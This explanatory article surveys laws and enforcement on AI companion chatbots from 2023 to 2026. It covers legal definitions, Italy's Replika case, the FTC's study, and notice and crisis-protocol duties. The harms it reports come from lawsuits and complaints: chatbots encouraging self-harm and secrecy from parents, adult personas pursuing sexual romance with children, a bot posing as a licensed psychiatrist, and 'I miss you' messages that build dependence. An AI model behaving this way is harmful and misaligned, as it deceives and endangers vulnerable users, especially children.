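# Regulation of AI companion chatbots over social and emotional harms

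## What counts as a companion chatbot, and which harms prompted regulation

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Some products are designed almost entirely for this purpose. Replika, made by Luka, gives each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people chat with characters that they or other users have written. Many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies sell mainly for work and study. Since 2023, regulators in Italy and the United States have acted on the harm that such products may do to users' safety, feelings and relationships, and their main concern has been children.

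A chatbot seems like a companion largely because its software stores details from earlier conversations. The software gives these to the language model with each new message, so a reply can mention last week's quarrel or the dog's name. A persona, which is a written description of a character, makes the model write as a girlfriend, a mentor or a therapist, with expressions of affection and worry. Many products also start conversations by sending a notification or asking about the user's day. None of this requires a special model, because a general-purpose one will act as a friend if instructed to. This is the main reason companion chatbots are hard to define in law.

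### The harms regulators cite

Many of the complaints appear together in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, California's second statute on the subject. The committee drew on an open letter that attorneys general from more than 40 US states and territories sent to AI developers in December 2025. Five harms recur:

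- Encouragement of suicide or self-harm, including advice on hiding the signs from parents.
- Sexual content for children. The attorneys general described bots with adult personas that pursued romances with children, among them a simulated 21-year-old that pressed a 12-year-old girl towards a sexual encounter.
- Belief that the bot is a person. Some bots claimed to be real humans who felt abandoned, which gave the child a reason to stay.
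- Emotional dependence, in which the user comes to rely on the bot for comfort and finds it hard to stop.
- Withdrawal from other people, as time with the bot replaces time with family and friends.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. For the first three, the letter lists conversations that parents had reported publicly. Such reports can show that an exchange took place, but not how common it is. For dependence and withdrawal, the committee relied partly on OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its model GPT-4o. Some early testers had written things like "This is our last day together" to the model, and OpenAI warned that such bonds might reduce people's need for human company. It hypothesized that this could help lonely users but also damage healthy relationships. The committee conceded that the full effects are unknown. There is also some evidence of benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum's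 *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts for a time.

Two deaths influenced legislators more than any study did. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexualised and dependent relationship and had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

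Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him conceal them. OpenAI has denied that its product caused the death. Legislators have often presented the family's allegations as fact, though they are not court findings. Relying on a newspaper report, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the boy's "companion" convinced him not to leave signs his parents might notice. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote Adam's Law and named it after Raine, announced that the boy had died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

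So many young people use chatbots that even a rare harm would affect many of them. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Goulding (2026) reports in *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* that a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found a similar share, and that most of those users had never told anyone. A survey by the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but this counts use for any reason, so it is a poor guide to how many depend on them.

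### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **February 2023.** Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, orders Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika. It fines the company in 2025.
- **September 2025.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into companion chatbots.
- **13 October 2025.** Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law, and vetoes a stricter bill, AB 1064. SB 243 takes effect on 1 January 2026.
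- **5 November 2025.** Article 47 of New York's General Business Law takes effect. It requires notices and crisis protocols, which are procedures for detecting talk of suicide and referring the user to help.
- **29 May 2026.** Colorado's governor signs a law on "conversational" AI services, effective 1 January 2027.
- **10 September 2026.** Newsom signs Adam's Law (SB 1119), which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.
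- **28 October 2026.** New York enacts Article 48, which bars twelve kinds of companion feature for minors from 1 January 2027.

More states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, bringing the total to twelve by 1 September, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect by then. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

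### Four legal definitions

SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". After the word "including", the definition lists human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next. "Including" often introduces examples, so one could argue that a bot without memory still qualifies. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read the definition more narrowly, as covering systems that can recall past interactions and can meet social needs when a user prompts them to.

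This test does not consider the maker's purpose or whether a reasonable person would take the bot for a human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), a law firm summary, includes the second question in the definition, but the statute uses it only to determine when the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, must give users a notice.

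California then excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and similar work;
- video game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers, provided that they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

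Article 47 instead defines companions by their design. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters. The law joins these three criteria with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them falls outside it. An operator could apparently take a companion app out of Article 47 by removing only the unprompted questions.

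New York's article also excludes systems for customer service, systems for internal business use, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The last exclusion matters most because it describes how companies present general assistants. Morrison Foerster concluded that the New York and California statutes cover substantially the same systems, while the Future of Privacy Forum found California's definition "slightly broader". The texts favour the second reading, and the difference looks more than slight when general assistants are considered.

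The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses a much broader term in Article 48 than the "AI companion" of Article 47. It defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This wording does not mention relationships, emotion or memory. The definition also includes every "AI companion" under Article 47, but without that article's exclusions. Article 48 has its own, narrower exemptions. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". There is no exemption for games, smart speakers or tutors.

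A fourth group of states defines the product by its form. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover systems that simulate human conversation and interaction. Their summary omits an important qualifier, "primarily", which appears in at least two of those laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) applies to a publicly accessible system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* also includes "primarily".

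Idaho adds nine exclusions. One covers any feature within another application that is not itself a conversational AI service, which could exempt a chatbot inside a social network. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) addressed that gap. It exempted features within other software only if their makers had not designed them to simulate emotional companionship, and it exempted no features of social media platforms.

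### The same products under each definition

The table applies the four tests to six products, with Idaho representing the "simulates human conversation" group. Several entries are readings of legal text that courts have had little time to interpret.

| Product | SB 243 | Article 47 | Article 48 | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Probably not | Covered | Unclear |
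| Game character that talks only about its game | Excluded | Not covered | Covered if it runs on generative AI | Excluded |
| Smart speaker | Excluded if it forms no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotion | Not covered unless it meets all three elements | Covered if it runs on generative AI | Excluded |
| Customer service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that | Exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else | Excluded if used only for that |
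| Tutor that recalls a pupil's worries | Probably covered | Depends on unprompted questions and design | Covered | Excluded if designed for a narrow topic |

Replika clearly counts as a companion chatbot under each of these laws, but customer service bots are harder to classify. Suppose a shop builds one on a general language model, and a lonely customer finds that it will also talk about a divorce. Article 47 excludes the bot because the business uses it solely for customer service, while Article 48 covers it because it can respond on other topics. California excludes bots "used only for customer service," and it is arguable whether that refers to the shop's use or the customer's.

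Small details can determine whether the tutor counts as a companion chatbot. Under Article 47, a program that remembers a pupil's fear of exams but waits for the pupil to raise it lacks one of the required elements. If it opens the next lesson by asking how the pupil is feeling, it has that element, though a lawyer could still argue that it wasn't designed to simulate a relationship. SB 243 has no exclusion for education, and comfort about exams is plausibly a social need. Adam's Law borrows SB 243's definition and exempts colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, as the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows. It has no such exemption for schools, so it still covers a tutor for twelve-year-olds, an age group it was written to protect.

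Whether Idaho's and Colorado's laws cover general assistants depends on the word "primarily". An assistant primarily simulates conversation if the test is form, because it does almost everything through conversation, but not if the test is purpose, because its users mostly want help with tasks such as correcting an essay or fixing code. Idaho's legislative papers support both readings. The statute covers what "primarily simulates" conversation, while the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* describes applications "designed primarily to simulate" it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules in August to clarify its state's act. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, has asked Colorado to declare that the phrase excludes general-purpose productivity tools, which suggests that the text does not already do so.

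### Whether the law should reach general assistants

A definition based on what a chatbot can do covers general assistants, because almost any of them can act as a friend on request. As Eichen and Leong read SB 243, an assistant that also has memory meets every part of its definition, and they expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The exclusion for productivity tools does little to exempt these assistants, since it applies only to bots used solely for productivity.

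The best reason to accept that breadth is that harm has appeared in products not marketed as companions. The Raine family's lawsuit, the case that gave Adam's Law its name, concerns ChatGPT, so a law limited to products marketed as companions would have missed it. The GAO notes that people widely use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, although experts warn that these products are not designed for it. Versions made for teenagers can also act like companions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media found that most of its safeguards failed and that it "talks to teens like a friend". A test based on marketing is also weak because operators write the marketing themselves.

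Some critics of broad definitions acknowledge the harm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the technology think tank ITIF, accepts that child suicides show a need for effective rules and recommends clear definitions with carve-outs. With nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced by August 2026, Ambrose fears a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without protecting children. NetChoice argues that "scope should track the risk", and sees that risk in companion-style services. The Future of Privacy Forum worries that operators may not know whether repeated contact amounts to a "sustained" relationship, and therefore whether the law applies to them.

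The strength of these objections depends on what the law requires of the chatbots it covers. The broad definition seems right for crisis referrals, because a general assistant can easily provide them and a suicidal user needs one whatever the product's label. The objections are stronger against a ban. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the bot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, illegal acts and other listed conduct, which hardly any operator of a general language model could guarantee. Newsom vetoed the bill because he said it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which keeps the broad definition but permits minors' use under conditions.

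New York's Article 48 covers more products than any of the other definitions, but it prohibits particular features, not the products themselves. A homework assistant counts as a "covered AI companion" but breaks no rule if it has none of those features. A game character that speaks as a living knight has a prohibited feature, even if it only talks about its game.

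## Using existing law: Italy's case against Replika and the FTC inquiry

Where no law deals with chatbots, authorities have to rely on duties that operators already have under other laws. European authorities can use data protection law, because a companion chatbot has to store what people confide in it to work. American authorities rely more on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. Italy's Garante has used data protection law to halt Replika and fine its developer. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, but it began with a study of companion chatbots rather than an enforcement action.

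### Halting Replika in Italy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, analysing and deleting information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. National authorities enforce the regulation and can order a controller to stop processing data during an investigation.

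The Garante looked into Replika on its own initiative after journalists tested the app and published the results. Its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an urgent order with immediate effect, required Luka to stop processing the data of all users in Italy. The order covered adults as well as children because Luka had no way of telling them apart. A language model cannot answer a message without processing it, so in practice the order closed the service in Italy. Luka blocked access to the app and website there.

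The Garante's reasons were largely about emotional effects. Luka marketed Replika as a way to improve users' mood, but the Garante warned that intervening in a user's mood could increase the risks for people who were still developing or "in a state of emotional fragility", according to a news report from the time, *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. The Garante also objected that the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children and that Luka had no valid legal basis for using their data. Luka said that it used people's data to perform its contract with them, but children in Italy cannot make binding contracts.

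On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision in the case, sets out in full. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- add an age gate, which is a page that asks for a date of birth;
- impose a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate had refused could not simply enter another date;
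- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data;
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18;
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Only the last of these six requirements concerned what the chatbot said. None limited affection, romance or the time a user could spend with the chatbot. Luka reported in July that it had met all six.

### The removal of erotic role-play

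Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, which distressed many users who had treated the chatbot as a partner. The change came at about the same time as the Italian order, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

Luka's own letters give some support to this. On 31 March 2023, in a list of steps connected with the order, the company told the Garante that it had restricted sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. In June it offered to end such conversations in Italy and to sell a "romantic" version without sexual content, using the customer's payment card as a further age check.

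But the order required Luka only to stop processing data in Italy. It did not require changes for users in other countries, and the June 2023 conditions did not ban sexual content. The order may have influenced Luka's decision, but the letters do not show that it was the cause.

### The three breaches

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing, so the Garante based its final decision on documents and on what Luka had written earlier. It assessed the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day of the urgent order.

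The first breach was Luka's failure to identify a legal basis for processing users' data. The GDPR allows processing only on one of six grounds, including the user's consent, the performance of a contract and the company's "legitimate interest". A company must choose the ground before it starts processing and tell users which one applies. In its policy, Luka said it used data where necessary for the service, where the user had consented, or where data protection law "otherwise authorized" it. Luka did not specify which of these applied to each use, so nobody could check whether the ground was suitable.

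The lack of a stated legal basis mattered most for training. Besides using conversations to generate replies, Luka used reactions such as "love" or "meaningless", satisfaction ratings and short chat extracts to improve its language model. Luka said it removed names and other identifiers from the extracts and shuffled them so that they could no longer be linked to anyone. The policy gave no legal basis for this second use. Luka later produced an impact assessment that relied on legitimate interest, but because it was undated, Luka could not use it to prove that it had chosen that basis in time. The Garante found a violation because Luka had not identified a legal basis, and did not decide whether legitimate interest would have been valid.

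The second breach concerned the privacy notice, which was available only in English. It did not distinguish between using data to run the chatbot and using it to develop the model, or explain how long Luka kept the data. It told children under 13 not to submit personal data, following an American children's privacy law, but did not mention that Luka also excluded those aged 13 to 17. It could also mislead users about whether Luka transferred their data to the United States and made automated decisions about them.

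The third was the lack of an age check. Luka said its app already had an age gate before the order. The Garante found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that the service did not block users who said they were children.

The GDPR articles that the Garante applied do not mention age checks. The Garante relied partly on "data minimisation", the rule that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's service was officially for adults only and needed no data about children, so whatever Luka collected from a child was too much. The Garante also relied on the duty to build in safeguards that match the risk to users. It dropped a charge about children's consent because Luka did not officially offer the service to children.

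By April 2025 Luka had corrected part of this. Its policy now gave a legal basis for each use and stated that Replika was for adults, though it was still only in English and still did not explain how long Luka kept the data. The new age check had three flaws:

- A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep the account.
- A child whom the gate had refused could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browsing window and giving another email address, even an invented one.
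- The software asked about age again only when a user stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then it only asked them to confirm that they were an adult.

With a check like this, a child who talked every evening about school would probably never face a question about age.

### The fine and the appeal

The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. Luka also had 30 days to correct its privacy notice and age check. An IAPP article, *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, describes the decision as reaffirming the 2023 ban, but the published text orders Luka to correct its data processing and does not renew the ban.

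The published decision omits the Garante's explanation of how it set the amount of the fine. 2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists three aggravating factors: systematic disregard of basic requirements, the large number of users, including children, and Replika's international reach. These factors are plausible, but readers cannot confirm them from the redacted text.

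Luka's fine was a quarter of the legal maximum. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its principles, according to *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, which discusses another of the Garante's fines. Replika reportedly earned about $2 million a month in early 2023. At that rate, 4% of a year's revenue is less than $1 million, so the €20 million limit would apply. The fine was equal to between two and three months' revenue at the same rate. In June 2026, Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* ranked it 74th among 3,051 GDPR fines.

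The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. It asked what kinds of data Luka had used, how Luka had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. The first case did not resolve whether a company may lawfully use what people tell a companion chatbot to improve a commercial model, and this inquiry can address that question.

Luka has appealed against the decision. In May 2026 the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending, without giving the grounds. Jurisdiction may be one. Under the EU's one-stop shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads on data processing that affects people in several member states. Luka claimed in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante rejected this because Luka had provided no company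 name, address or documents, and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

This question became more important in March 2026, when the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before then. The judge disagreed and held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

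The charges against Luka also concern a date in the past, so the same reasoning could help Luka if it proved that it had a Dutch establishment before April 2025. The evidence in the decision falls far short of proving this. The OpenAI ruling also did not settle the main legal question, which was whether the GDPR required OpenAI to verify users' ages. OpenAI had disputed the Garante's view that it did, but the judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone.

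### How far data law reached the emotional harm

Luka would have avoided all three breaches if it had published a complete notice in Italian, named a legal basis for every use of personal data and kept all children out. Replika could still have told a lonely adult every night how much it had missed them, and that adult could still have come to depend on it. The emotionally fragile adults whom the Garante mentioned in 2023 would have gained little from its final decision except a clearer privacy notice. A chatbot that gave tax advice would also have committed the first two breaches if it had used the same privacy policy.

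Data law fits the risk to children better, because an effective age check keeps them away from sexual replies and simulated romance, whatever the legal reason for requiring it. The Garante also treated the emotional risk as making the third breach more serious, though not as a breach in itself. It cited the sensitive nature of the conversations and foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

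Article 9 of the GDPR might have brought the case closer to the intimate content of the chats, because it restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health and sex life. The Garante cited it in the 2023 order, and Luka answered that users give explicit consent by sharing such details spontaneously. That argument is weak, because a person who tells a chatbot about their depression has not clearly agreed to anything. But the formal charges of 2024 did not include Article 9, so the final decision did not settle the point.

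The Garante's most useful power was probably the urgent order. It took effect at once, before the Garante had proved a breach, while the fine came 26 months later. The order's speed is a good reason for a regulator worried about children to use data law, even though the law was not written for this kind of harm. But the halt lasted only until the Garante accepted Luka's promises about notices and age checks, because those were the duties it could enforce.

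### The FTC's study

The FTC can sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. On 11 September 2025 it announced that seven companies would receive such orders: OpenAI, X.AI, Snap, Character.AI's developer Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta Platforms along with its subsidiary Instagram (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The commissioners approved the orders 3–0.

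Most of these companies are better known for general assistants or social networks than for companion apps. The FTC asked what they had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions", which covers a general assistant whenever someone uses it as a friend, so the FTC did not need to decide whether each product met a legal definition of a companion.

Luka was not among the seven companies, although three advocacy groups had filed a 67-page complaint about Replika with the FTC in January 2025. According to IAPP, the groups alleged that Luka had invented testimonials, misrepresented scientific research and designed the chatbot to make users emotionally dependent. Unlike the Italian case, the complaint directly addressed Replika's emotional design.

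The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), a law firm summary, lists the main questions. The FTC wanted to know how the companies:

- make money from user engagement;
- process what users write and generate replies;
- develop and approve characters;
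- test for harmful effects before and after release;
- reduce those effects, particularly on children;
- use disclosures and advertising.

The first question may be the most valuable. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason to keep a chatbot that discourages them from leaving, and only its internal records can show whether it acted on that reason. The answers about testing could also help show how common the harms are.

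The commissioners differed in how much they emphasized enforcement. Chairman Andrew Ferguson described protecting children as a priority but also stressed that the United States should keep its lead in AI. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of how companion bots affect children's mental health. Commissioner Mark Meador was more open to lawsuits. In a statement quoted by TechYes, he argued that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if the facts showed a violation. He expected those facts to come from later, targeted investigations, if warranted, and not from the study alone.

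In June 2026 Ferguson expected the report in 2027 and wanted to understand the market before enforcing the law. Studying the market first is reasonable for a new kind of product, but it is slow. Many of the state laws passed in 2026 take effect during 2027, so legislators will have chosen their rules before they can read its findings.

### Enforcement under consumer law

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 is separate from its study of companion chatbots. Anthropic did not receive one of the study's 2025 orders, and OpenAI's order did not mean that the FTC suspected it of an offence.

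If the FTC brings a case about companion chatbots, deception will be easier to prove than dependence. A company engages in deception if it makes a misleading claim that is likely to affect customers' choices. A false promise that an app relieves anxiety fits that test well, and a bot's false statement that it is human might too. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

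Emotional dependence does not fit the second test well. An adult can usually stop using an app, at least in theory, and many users value its companionship. Since 1980 the FTC's policy has also been that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case about a child who was encouraged to self-harm would be much stronger, because the injury is physical and a child is less able to avoid it.

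State attorneys general are using their states' own consumer laws without waiting for the FTC's report. Florida sued under such a law in June 2026, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. A state suing under these laws doesn't have to show that a product is a "companion", so the exclusions in the newer chatbot laws give the company no defence. The state must still prove its allegations and persuade a court that words like "unfair" cover the way a chatbot talks. Even if it wins, the judgment binds only the company that was sued, and other operators have to work out which of their own features a court would condemn.

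## Notices and crisis protocols: the first New York and California laws

Article 47 and SB 243 remove some of that guesswork by setting the same requirements for every operator they cover. Both rely mainly on notices that the chatbot is not human and on crisis protocols.

### New York's two duties

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), archived by AGORA, includes Article 47, which requires operators to give every user a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give the notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The requirement applies regardless of the user's age, and it covers long-time users who already know they are talking to a machine.

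The law also requires operators of AI companions to have a crisis protocol. They must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and must at least refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Article 47 does not require operators to publish the protocol or report how often it is used, so outsiders can learn little about it except by testing the chatbot.

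### California's longer list

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives operators three duties towards all users:

- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not.
- The operator must keep a crisis protocol and publish details of it online.
- The app or website must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

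If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must by default remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written erotic story that doesn't tell the minor to do anything seems to fall outside that wording. Adam's Law will replace these rules for minors in July 2027.

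Under the reasonable-person test, Replika probably doesn't have to give the notice, because it openly sells artificial friends. The test is harder to apply to "Emilie", a character on Character.AI over which Pennsylvania sued the developer in May 2026. According to the law firm Dechert, the complaint alleges that Emilie claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years and gave a false licence number. A user could reasonably take her for a human doctor, although a company might reply that everyone on Character.AI knows the characters are artificial. SB 243 doesn't specify whether a court should judge the whole app or the single conversation, when the notice must appear, or whether the operator must repeat it.

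California's crisis protocol, unlike New York's, also covers what the chatbot writes. It must prevent "the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content to the user". That clearly covers encouraging suicide but, read literally, might also cover gently asking how long the user has felt suicidal. A cautious operator could therefore make the chatbot give a hotline number and change the subject, which would be a poor response to someone who had just confided in it.

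From 1 July 2027, operators must report yearly to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols. The reports must not identify users, and the office will post data from them online. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The official digest printed with the act omits this requirement, and Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods.

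### A seven-hour conversation

Suppose a user talks to a companion chatbot from 4 pm to 11 pm without a break. It is their first conversation of the day, both laws cover the product, and the app makes clear that the companion is artificial.

| User | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | "Not human" notice at 4 pm, 7 pm and 10 pm | No notice during the conversation |
| 15-year-old whose age the operator knows | The same three notices | Disclosure that it is AI, then a reminder at 7 pm and 10 pm to take a break and that it is not human |

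If the companion convincingly claimed to be a person, the operator would have to give the Californian adult a notice too. A 15-year-old who had registered as 19 would be treated like the adult until the operator learned the truth. In either state, the operator would have to refer any of these users to a crisis service if they wrote that they wanted to die.

Neither law defines a "continuing" interaction. If the New Yorker closes the app for dinner at 6.30 pm and returns at 7.15 pm, the operator could argue that a new interaction has begun. The operator would not have to give another opening notice, because the user has already had one that day, and the next reminder would move to 10.15 pm. The user would see two notices instead of three.

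### What SB 243 lost in the legislature

Adults in California get no routine notice because the legislature removed that requirement from SB 243. The version a Senate committee analysed in April 2025 required notices to every user at the start and every three hours, much as New York's law does. That version also required outside audits and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging people to use them more.

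The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, shows that these provisions were still in the bill in late August. It cites one tactic that worried supporters, which is that some companions send messages such as "I miss you" when a user goes quiet. The ban on encouraging use could have covered those messages. The act that Newsom signed in October has no audits and omits the ban, which was the part of the bill most directly aimed at emotional dependence in adults. The act does add break reminders and sexual content limits for known minors.

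Several groups had pressed for changes or defended the bill:

- The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch supported the ban on unpredictable rewards, which it linked to compulsive use.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the ban restricted speech to adults without enough evidence of addiction. It also considered the crisis protocol too vague and the suitability warning too broad.
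- A business coalition led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost of notices, reports and audits. It also wanted the attorney general, and not private individuals, to enforce the law.

The opponents got only part of what they wanted. The crisis protocol, the suitability warning and the private right of action all stayed in the bill. It is unclear which objections persuaded the legislature.

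The yearly report also changed. The bill would originally have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. In a July 2025 analysis, California's Assembly Judiciary Committee warned that this might violate the constitutional right to free speech. A federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other content. The committee noted that the bill's author wanted to refine the wording. The final version requires operators to report the number of referrals instead, so the public will not learn how often chatbots bring up suicide unprompted.

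### How well a protocol detects a crisis

The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether a protocol works. An operator can detect suicidal talk with a classifier, a program that scores each message for signs of danger, and show a hotline number when the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are joking, quoting a song or writing a murder mystery.

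Suppose users send 100,000 messages, of which 100 express suicidal thoughts. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will make 1,089 referrals, 90 correct and 999 mistaken. A classifier that catches only half of the suicidal messages, with the same rate of false alarms, will make 1,049. The two operators would report almost the same number to California, although one missed 10 suicidal messages and the other missed 50.

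Suicidal intent is harder to detect when a message's meaning depends on context. In the exchanges that the Assembly's analysis quotes, Sewell Setzer first wrote openly about suicide, and the character told him not to talk like that. On his last night he asked about coming "home" to her. That message doesn't mention death, so a classifier would probably miss it unless it also read the earlier conversation, which would give it a better chance.

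Neither law sets a minimum detection rate. The Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote that many companion chatbots had no protocol and that users could often get around the safeguards of those that did. It relied on press reports and gave no rates. Scripted conversations would give firmer evidence, because testers know in advance which messages should trigger a referral. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used a similar design to look for harmful replies more generally. The researchers ran nine personas through 25 scenarios on Replika and then on Character.AI, where they collected 1,586 pairs of messages and replies. They labelled 15.1% of Character.AI's replies as caring, but a caring tone does not show that a chatbot has recognised a crisis. To measure how reliably it does so, an operator would need to count the crises it missed.

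### Whether reminders help

The best evidence suggests that a "not human" notice has very little effect on adults who already know they are talking to an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw none. The banner changed trust and the other ratings of the chatbot by less than 0.08 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. It also had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or meant to repair the relationship.

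A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The warning reduced users' trust and their stated likelihood of returning, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and the chatbot's advice influenced them about as much. This matters for companion chatbots because feeling cared for is much of their appeal.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar result with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, a statistically equivalent result. People felt no less warmly towards the labelled chatbot. At least 98% in each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information.

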